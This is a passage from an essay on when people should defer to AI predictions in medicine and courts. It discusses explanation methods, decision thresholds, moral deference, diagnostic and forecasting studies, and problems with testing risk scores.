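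His argument is stronger when applied to the human judges who now use predictions. It doesn't apply to a judge who treats a risk score as one fact among others and sentences for reasons she can defend. But if she bases the sentence on the score alone and then writes an opinion to fit, her opinion is as disconnected from her decision as the monster's would be.

### Explanations added afterwards

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) examines two leading explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, and concludes that neither can supply the missing reasons by extracting them from the system.

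LIME takes one person's case and builds a linear model that imitates the opaque system for very similar cases. The linear model gives each factor a fixed weight, and these weights serve as the explanation. Suppose a bank's system multiplies an applicant's income by his savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves a loan if the score is at least 13. Nobody at the bank knows this. Steve has an income of 2 and savings of 5, so he scores 10 and the bank refuses him. Close to his case, each extra unit of income adds 5 points and each extra unit of savings adds 2, so the explanation is that income matters most. Stacey has an income of 5 and savings of 2, so she also scores 10, but the explanation for her is that savings matter most.

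Steve then takes a better-paid job and spends some of his savings on the move, which leaves him with an income of 4 and savings of 3. According to the explanation he was given, he should now score 16 and get the loan. He scores 12, and the bank refuses him again. The explanation fails because, as Babic and colleagues put it, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

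SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. In one example, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice books first, the fare is 10 dollars and adding Bob raises it by 10. If Bob books first, the fare is 15 dollars and adding Alice raises it by 5. Averaging over the two orders, Alice owes 7.50 and Bob 12.50. SHAP divides a prediction among the facts about a person in the same way.

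To apply it to Steve's first refusal, we can compare him with a reference applicant whose income and savings are both 4, for a score of 16. Replacing the reference income with Steve's lowers the score by 8 if his income goes in first and by 10 if it goes in second, an average loss of 9. His savings add 4 or 2, an average gain of 3. Together, these averages account for the drop from 16 to Steve's score of 10. This is correct and possibly useful, but a reader of either explanation wouldn't learn that the system multiplies the two numbers.

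Babic and colleagues express the problem using a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. The explanation methods LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide something like a motivating reason, but they produce a story built afterwards to fit a single result. Babic and several co-authors criticised these methods in 2021, and he and Cohen later called them "fool's gold". They warn that people who discover that an explanation was unfaithful will trust the system even less.

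Durán and Jongsma think the difficulty is more general. A doctor who relies on an explaining program needs some reason to believe that it represents the original program correctly. If she can't follow the explaining program either, she has the same problem with it. This is perhaps too pessimistic, because people can run both programs on many cases and compare the results. But Steve's explanation matched perfectly until he changed jobs, so matching results don't prove that the two programs work in the same way.

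Recent research hasn't settled whether faithful explanations of large models are possible. Babic and colleagues (2026) still regard general-purpose models as black boxes. They call it misleading to try to uncover a model's internal mechanism and impossible to describe how its inputs relate to its outputs, citing a 2025 paper by Arvan. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, take no position. They accept that every faithful explanation may turn out to be too complicated for a person to understand, but they expect technical progress to continue.

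### Readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather avoid the problem by building models that people can read. In a 2019 passage that Ross quotes, she argues that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, a readable model might find and use it too. She admits that building readable models takes skill, and that researchers now train in deep learning instead. She also allows that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but she had not yet come across one.

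Babic and colleagues support readable models where developers can build them, but doubt that this will often be possible for images, free text or genetic data. A brain scan contains a huge number of points, none of which means much alone, whereas a prisoner could understand and check every input to Burgess's parole tally.

Readable models may also make their users more accurate. Lim and colleagues describe a doctor who plans one treatment and finds that a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that a genetic disposition to a certain disease is more common in that group, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the model had made a false association and reject its advice. With an opaque model, she could defer or refuse, but she couldn't examine why its recommendation differed from hers. Lim and colleagues also cite a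 study of cardiac arrest patients in which a model linked creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure in blood, to how patients fared. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score to help decide who should get a particular treatment.

A readable system that was right 88% of the time would beat an opaque one that was right 90% of the time if its reasons let the user make three more good overrides than bad ones in every hundred cases. Lim and colleagues treat this help with overriding as a benefit to weigh against any loss of accuracy, and they don't claim that transparency is always required.

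### Trust based on testing

Some philosophers doubt that people need reasons from the system. Durán and Jongsma apply computational reliabilism (which Koskinen criticises for leaving out trust) to medicine. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy, and medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the program is reliable, even if none of them can follow the calculation.

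Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check that its results aren't caused by a flaw such as a poor simplification. Durán and Jongsma give expert judgment particular weight in medicine because a system's reliability can vary from place to place. Watson for Oncology, for example, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

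Durán and Jongsma are less clear about transparency. They say that their theory, computational reliabilism, doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In any case, the theory is about when to believe a result. They hold that a trustworthy result doesn't by itself justify a doctor in acting on it, so the theory can't show that a patient is owed nothing more than a trustworthy result.

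The philosopher Alex John London replies more directly to the demand for reasons. In a 2019 article that Bjerring and Busch quote, he points out that doctors often don't know how a disease develops or why a treatment works, and that opaque decisions "are commonplace in medicine". Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol. Nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

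Bjerring and Busch reply that even when a drug is poorly understood, a doctor can tell her patient things such as who took part in the trials, how researchers tested it and what the statistics showed. But an opaque network might rely on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that nobody could make sense of.

This reply only partly succeeds. If researchers have validated Mary's network properly, her doctor can describe that study just as he would describe a drug trial. But he can't tell her which facts about her produced the 92%. That gap matters more for a prediction than for a painkiller, because everyone with a headache gets the same tablet, whereas the prediction is specific to Mary. She wants to know why her risk is so high when other women's isn't, and a study of the network's overall accuracy doesn't explain that.

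### The charge of a double standard

Critics also object that the demand for reasons holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Ross describes two sides of this debate. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that many proposed rules would require AI to be more transparent than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that there may be a double standard but think the higher standard for AI is appropriate.

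Ross thinks both sides are wrong to compare AI with ordinary people making ordinary decisions, whom we expect to explain themselves in terms that most others can understand. She compares AI with specialists, whom patients trust because licensing bodies and medical boards have checked their competence. If people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, she argues, other checks could serve the same purpose.

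She doesn't approve every black box on these grounds. She adapts three conditions from the philosopher John Hardwig's work on when laypeople should defer to experts:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the opaque system.
- Transparent models can't practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time available, and the cause is real inability and not an unwillingness to spend the resources.

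Ross expects these conditions to exclude many opaque systems already in use. An opaque tool for parole decisions would probably have difficulty meeting them, since a readable tally was adequate for the task in 1928.

Her answer works well against people who want reasons in order to know whom to trust, but less well for someone who wants to contest a decision. A convict may accept that an expert is licensed and usually right, and still think the expert was wrong about him. To argue that on appeal, he needs to know what the expert relied on.

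### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues think the subject of an automated decision is owed a justification, and that people can justify a system's decisions without either knowing how it reached them or merely trusting it. An explanation might not help. They imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating donated organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. People would trust this rule less if they understood it.

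For Babic and colleagues, justifying a decision means giving an acceptable ethical defence of how the system distributes expected benefits and harms. In one example, an opaque system ranks 100 patients for kidneys. The first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to healthy black patients in their twenties. A black patient in 57th place asks why he is so low. A list of the system's weights would not help him. He needs to know whether his place is defensible given considerations such as need, the likely success of a transplant, years of life gained and a refusal to count race. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how it could be in so extreme a case. They are sceptical about automating such justifications, because data alone can't determine which moral principles should take priority.

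Their legal comparison conflicts directly with Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view. An American appeals court reviewing a trial judge's decision checks whether her stated reasons are sound, not whether they really moved her, which she may not know herself. If this is good enough for human judges, Volokh's proposal looks much better. But Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter, which suggests that appeals courts can ignore a judge's motives only because they presume she acted in good faith. Nobody can simply extend that presumption to an opaque system, although extensive testing might provide some support for it.

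Justification can also require more explanation than the theory suggests. Babic and colleagues describe a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, and black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the measure of sickness misses illness in black patients. Someone has to find out which is true, and researchers could probably do so by testing the measure on each group, without looking inside the system.

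An individual can't learn from such tests whether the system was wrong about him. A hospital might have an excellent policy and still put a patient in 57th place because someone typed his blood test results incorrectly. To discover the mistake, he needs to see the information about him that the system used. The hospital can usually provide this even when nobody can explain what the system did with it.

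### Why a scan and a sentence may differ

The demand for reasons is weakest when someone can soon check the answer, the person concerned can refuse what follows, and everyone involved wants the same thing. The radiologist's flag nearly meets these conditions. Another scan or an operation may show whether the patient has a bleed, he can normally decline treatment, and he and the radiologist both want the right diagnosis. If he is unconscious and bleeding, waiting for a fuller explanation could kill him. Like the economist's, the flag is also a forecast, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection doesn't apply to it.

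Mary's case is harder. Her network also makes a forecast, but she may lose both breasts because of it, and if she has the operation she will never find out whether the hormones would have worked. She has a strong but limited claim to whatever reasons her doctor can obtain. If the only readable model were much less accurate, she might sensibly choose the opaque one, provided her doctor told her what she was giving up.

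A criminal sentence differs from a medical scan in several ways that make reasons more important. The court imposes it on someone who can't refuse, and partly for the benefit of other people. A forecast that the defendant will reoffend may later prove right or wrong, but no later event can show that five years was the right sentence, so accuracy can't replace the judge's reasons. Opacity is also harder to justify on practical grounds, because a readable formula can easily use criminal records and ages. A patient who doubts what the AI flagged can ask for another scan, but a defendant whose score includes someone else's conviction can correct it only if the court shows him what went into the score.

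## The view that a prediction does not settle what to do

Even if a court shows a defendant everything that went into his score, and the score is accurate, the judge still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose 30% of people with his score reoffend if she releases them before trial. For every ten she detains, she prevents three on average from reoffending and locks up seven who would not have reoffended. Whether that is justified depends on how bad the crimes are compared with needless detention, which the score doesn't measure.

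Statements about what is or will be true don't by themselves entail anything about what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", and usually trace it to David Hume. On this view, even an accurate prediction leads to an instruction only if someone has built values into the predictor or into the rules for using it.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) applies the argument to doctors. A doctor choosing a treatment for a patient, Hannah, needs evaluative premises as well as evidence. One treatment might stop Hannah from doing something she cares about very much, and her religion might rule out another. Statistics about how patients respond to these treatments include neither consideration, so an AI output can't determine the decision "regardless of how accurate and reliable it is". Holm therefore thinks that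 presenting AI as better than experts is misleading in a clinical context.

This limits the duty to defer but doesn't refute it. The track-record argument is about which estimate to believe, and Holm's point gives a doctor no reason to replace a better estimate with her own. If a treatment has a 20% chance of working, Hannah's religion doesn't change that chance.

### The decision threshold

Decision theory offers a simple way to add the missing values. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a man should have a biopsy for cancer. Let p be the probability that he has cancer, F the cost of a false alarm (a needless biopsy) and M the cost of a miss. "Cost" here means harm of any kind. If she orders the biopsy, it will be needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If she doesn't, she will miss a cancer with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. She should order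 it when waiting has the higher expected cost:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which she should act. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%; if it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A man with a 10% risk should therefore have the biopsy at 19 to 1 but not at 4 to 1, although the prediction is the same. Among 100 such men, doing all the biopsies means 90 needless ones, and doing none means 10 missed cancers. Those 10 misses are as bad as 190 needless biopsies at 19 to 1, but only 40 at 4 to 1.

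Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, say doctors can express such preferences as a threshold, the lowest risk at which they would act. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. She might lower it for a worried man with young children and raise it for an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. Vickers and colleagues think it would be unreasonable for anyone to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy. Some threshold is necessary, though, because, as they point out, nobody could use a model's estimate of 40% risk to make a decision without knowing whether that was high or low.

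The ratio of harms also affects which method counts as better. Vickers and colleagues imagine a group of men, 10% of whom have a serious cancer, and a test that catches 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. The table applies their figures to 1,000 men, counting each needless biopsy as one unit of harm.

| Policy | Men classified correctly | Needless biopsies | Missed cancers | Harm at 19 to 1 | Harm at 4 to 1 |
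| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biopsy nobody | 900 | 0 | 100 | 1,900 | 400 |
| Follow the test | 850 | 90 | 60 | 1,230 | 330 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Biopsying nobody is the most accurate policy, because most of the men are healthy. But if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, it is also the most harmful policy, and the least accurate policy is the best. The earlier comparison of a system that is right 90% of the time with a doctor who is right 80% of the time assumed that both kinds of error were equally bad. A doctor who hears that a system is more accurate than she is should therefore ask which errors it makes.

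A threshold can justify acting against the system's answer while accepting that it is probably right. Suppose that half of the radiologist's patients have a bleed, and that she is right on 80% of scans and the system on 90%, as before. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each is equally accurate on scans with and without a bleed. If she sees a bleed and the system finds none, the chance of a bleed is 31%. The system is probably right, but if the threshold for another scan is 5%, she should order one. If only one patient in ten had a bleed, the chance would be just under 5%, and she shouldn't.

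Often somebody has set the threshold before she sees any result. Her system shows a flag rather than a probability, so its developers or the hospital must have chosen how suspicious a scan has to be to be flagged. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes how a programme called PREDICT handles this choice. Its staff show clinicians how many alerts each threshold would produce, how many would be correct and how many real cases they would catch. The clinicians then choose a threshold, partly based on what is feasible. That is sensible, but a short-staffed hospital might choose a higher threshold than its patients would want, and a radiologist who sees no flag could take that as a medical finding when it results from a staffing decision.

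The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally harmful side effect. For someone with a 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so it is worth taking only above that risk. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a trial in which earlier detection of a rise in CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, led doctors to start chemotherapy earlier, but the patients did not live longer. Here the missing premise was a fact about the treatment rather than a value judgement, so a better predictor could in principle supply it.

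### Choosing what to predict

Developers also make a value judgement when they choose what a system predicts. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex illnesses who should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and that its users treated high predicted costs as a sign of high need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients.

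As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

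The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validation, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. A manager might have had good reason to defer to it when planning next year's budget, but much less reason when choosing whom to help, and better predictions of cost would not have changed that.

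Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic hospital, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they acknowledged this limit. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. Even a better target involves a value judgement. Counting chronic illnesses measures need more closely than counting dollars does, but someone has to decide whether a patient with three mild illnesses needs more help than a patient with one very painful one.

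### Rudner on accepting a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Rudner found similar value judgements inside science. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the fact that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

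One objection to Rudner's argument is that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey defended the objection, arguing that scientists don't accept or reject hypotheses. An AI system that outputs "10%" looks much like the scientist Jeffrey described.

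Rudner's answer does not hold as a matter of logic, because a person can be 10% confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about her confidence. It fits better as a description of a hospital deciding whether to use a system. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would leave its ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would decline a biopsy. Someone has to decide how much testing is enough to rule out such errors, and that depends on how harmful they would be.

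In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject Rudner's conclusion. They think his argument shows only that scientists are fallible. In their view, science has its own non-arbitrary standards for sufficient evidence, and bringing in social values would encourage wishful thinking and make disagreements harder to resolve. But they distinguish scientific conclusions from practical decisions, so even if they are right, the radiologist still needs values to decide whether to order another scan. Their worry about social values supports giving her a probability as well as a flag, since doctors and patients with different values could then use the same number.

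### Adding the values to the system

A defender of automated decisions could accept all this and propose putting the values into the system. If the doctor enters a ratio of 19 to 1, the system can recommend a biopsy for the man with a 10% risk. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) discusses a more ambitious version, the "microdirective" of the legal scholars Casey and Niblett. Lawmakers would set a goal, and a system would turn it into an exact command for each person, such as a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

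That command is an "ought", derived from predictions together with a goal. But a goal such as safe and uninterrupted traffic doesn't specify how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one injury, and the figure of 51.2 depends on that trade-off. If the lawmakers don't decide it, the developers will have to. Günther also worries that people who only follow directives would lose their capacity for moral judgement, and therefore their ability to criticise unjust laws. He considers this a matter of degree, and doesn't object to cars that slow down automatically or to tools that help judges assess negligence.

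A system might instead predict Hannah's values from her past choices, which would be useful if she were unconscious. "Hannah would refuse this treatment" is still a prediction, and it bears on what to do only if doctors should respect what she would want. But nearly everyone accepts that premise, so the logical gap between the prediction and the decision makes little practical difference here. If the estimate is sound and Hannah's values are clear, her doctor ought to act on them and can't use that gap as an excuse not to.

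The gap between a prediction and a decision matters more for a defendant than for a patient. A needless biopsy and a missed cancer both harm the patient, who can weigh one against the other. Needless detention harms the defendant, but a wrong release harms someone else, so no one person's preferences can set the risk threshold for detention. Even if a system accurately predicted which threshold most voters would choose, that wouldn't show the threshold was fair to the defendant.

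### Deference on moral questions

If decisions need moral premises, perhaps people could defer to AI systems about those too. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Relying on the map app seems fine, but Howell and many others feel that something is wrong with relying on the moral app, even if it is known to be reliable.

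In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If someone else is more likely to judge a moral question correctly, deferring to them can be required and even admirable. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) retells an example from Karen Jones that supports this view. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and the women he knows are better at it. Jones thinks he should have taken their word that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

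This resembles the track-record argument, but a moral record is harder to check because a person seems to need the right answers already to judge an adviser's. Howell replies that people could test an adviser on questions they can judge for themselves, and then defer on others. That would be risky with an opaque system, since success on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, where people most want advice.

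Sarah McGrath asks why moral deference should seem odd if there are objective moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates her question with an example in which Luc asks Sarah, whom he regards as a geography expert, where Tartu is, and believes her when she says Estonia. If morality were a similar field of inquiry, taking an expert's word about right and wrong should seem just as ordinary. The paper's own explanation is that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. That reason for suspicion would not count against a moral adviser who really was better placed. McGrath usually appears among the "pessimists" about moral deference, though the notes to her interview *Are there moral experts* list a discussion of why talk of optimism and pessimism is misguided.

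Hills, the best-known pessimist, argues that reliable advice can give someone moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to follow and give the explanation, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told her to, she does the right thing, but Hills thinks her action lacks moral worth because she isn't responding to what makes it right. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that deference may therefore be less than ideal, but that this doesn't make it bad or show that anyone would understand more by ignoring reliable advice. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

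Howell thinks the problem lies in the person's character, not in the act of deferring. Someone could learn from an app that suffering is bad and still feel nothing when other people suffer. Hills replies that a true belief might be a first step towards the right feelings, and that people who work out moral truths for themselves can also fail to care. Enoch also explains the unease about deferring partly through emotion, and sees it as part of a general discomfort with opaque evidence in moral matters.

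Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, takes a plausible middle position by separating how people form a moral belief from how they sustain it. There is nothing wrong with believing for twenty years, purely on someone's word, that arctic foxes live in a certain area. It is more disappointing if someone has believed for twenty years that it is wrong to hunt them to extinction, and still has no reason except that someone said so. Knutzen therefore accepts deference when a decision is urgent, but expects people who can think the question through to do so later. By this standard, a doctor on a night shift could follow an opaque system's ranking of whom to treat first, but her hospital shouldn't still be using the system's rankings years later if nobody there can defend the priorities behind them.

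Howell's distinctions help show how much moral deference is involved in relying on a medical system. He sees no special problem in deferring to someone who just knows more of the relevant facts. He is more troubled when an adviser works out what follows from a person's own values, especially if that person doesn't know which values the adviser used. He is most troubled when the person takes her basic values from the adviser. A doctor who accepts a 10% risk estimate and applies her patient's own threshold for a biopsy defers only about facts. If the system just outputs "biopsy", she can't tell how much of her deference is moral unless someone tells her what it predicts and which threshold it applies. Developers can often disclose both, but a general-purpose model that recommends a biopsy in conversation may have no explicit threshold to disclose.

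## Whether the systems predict better, and whether human overrides help

A doctor who defers to a system only about the facts still needs it to be better than she is at establishing them. The examples so far have assumed this, with a system that is right 90% of the time and a doctor who is right 80%. Real comparisons are more complicated. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better when they have it. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A tool might predict fairly well and still be worse than the judges, or it might predict better than the judges and make no difference because they ignore it.

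### Diagnosis

The comparison closest to ordinary hospital work appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave the records of 76 real patients from the hospital's emergency department to a language model from OpenAI's o1 series and to two experienced physicians. The model and each physician gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the patient's illness, at three points in each patient's care: triage on arrival, the first examination by an emergency doctor, and admission to the hospital. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, reports that each scorer answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time when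 asked to guess the source of a list.

At triage, the model identified the correct diagnosis or something very close to it for 67.1% of patients (51), while the two physicians did so for 50.0% (38) and 55.3% (42), according to the medical reference service epocrates. The model's lead seems to shrink as more information becomes available. In the preprint, which has 79 cases and slightly different figures, the model led the better physician by about 11 percentage points at triage and by 4 at admission.

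The study tested o1, which was already old when the study came out. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*, Thomas Buckley, one of the researchers, called the model's release at the end of 2024 "kind of like ancient history". Current models would probably do better with the same records.

It is less clear how far the result applies to emergency medicine. The model worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also use images, sounds and the patient's manner. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* reports that Adam Rodman, another of the researchers, doubts the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language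 model*, objected to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions, because the model only gave second opinions. Brodeur and colleagues themselves make a similar point, that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgently to treat people and where to send them.

In another experiment, the researchers used teaching cases to compare how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model and physicians listed. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider even when they are unlikely. The model's lists typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians' lists. With only 18 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a doctor who cares most about not missing a dangerous condition has weaker evidence for deferring to the model than the 67% figure suggests.

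The gap was wider in a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which *Science* published in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) gives the figures as 83% for the system and 36% for the physicians.

These cases were simulations that Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for their preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The person or system making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model with access to the full file supplies the answers. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list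 of hypotheses, one who argues against the leading hypothesis and one who watches the cost of tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working without the panel suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it.

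The comparison group in the preprint was 21 generalists from the United States and Britain. Microsoft's researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the original cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answers. This was sensible, but it meant that the generalists worked alone and from memory on cases they would often have sent to a specialist. They averaged 20% in the preprint, while the published figure for physicians is 36%. The study is good evidence that a generalist with no help should take the system's suggestions seriously on a baffling case, but much weaker evidence about whether a hospital team should.

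### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments make a cleaner comparison, because people and systems answer the same questions and events later show who was right. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

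In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems answering newer questions.

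Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, is unconvinced. Its *Not So Fast* argues that anyone could settle many of the benchmark's questions with a sports database or climate records, and that the systems might be largely repeating prediction market prices. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point about prices matters for deference, because someone who has already seen the prices learns nothing from a system that repeats them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, holds that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks researchers still have to find out how well the systems do on other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

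If an AI system predicts only as well as the best human forecasters, they have no reason to defer to it, but most people who need a forecast are much less accurate and so have a strong reason to.

### Risk scores in court

The tools that courts use are much less accurate. Researchers usually report their accuracy as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six American pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Even at the top of that range, a tool ranks about a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round. For sentencing tools, the larger studies found values from 0.57 to 0.75.

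This is better than guessing, but it doesn't show that the tools beat judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that direct comparisons are difficult and have produced mixed results. They add that most of these tools are old-fashioned weighted formulas, not machine learning. When a tool is opaque, as the commercial product COMPAS is, this is largely because the vendor discloses little. Machine learning has shown no consistent advantage here, perhaps because a court record contains only a few relevant facts.

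### From the test to the job

A system's good test record covers only the cases in the test, and the cases at work may differ. For example, none of the simulated patients used to test MAI-DxO was healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one.

This matters even if the system's accuracy never changes. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90% of people who have a disease and 90% of people who don't. If half the patients it is tested on have the disease, 90% of its positive results are correct. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease. The system flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 people without the disease, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct. A doctor who still expected 90% of the flags to be correct would trust them far too much.

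Sometimes a system's accuracy falls. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that lie-detection software is right between 60% and 90% of the time, depending on the study, and that what works on one kind of statement often fails on another. A tool can also lose the information it needs. One American city had to stop using its bail tool in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews.

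A system can also predict well on average but badly for a particular group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention research showing that risk tools that ignore gender can overestimate how likely women are to reoffend. Developers can test for some of these problems. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested an AI system for reviewing debt cases by replacing the defendants' names with names that suggested a different race or gender. Its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. However, they changed only the names, and they note that addresses or spending patterns might still introduce bias.

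### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing judges with an algorithm is also difficult because a court learns whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the judges' own decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or "label".

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 miss their court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Of those 70, 8 misbehave. The judge jails the other 10, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 8, if all 10 had behaved well, to 18, if all had misbehaved. The judge's 12 is within that range, so the data don't show whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

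Released people with similar records may have behaved better than those 10 would have. The judge may have detained the 10 because of something the records omit, such as a threat made in court. If so, they were more dangerous than their records suggest, and estimating their behaviour from that of the released people would make the algorithm look better than it is.

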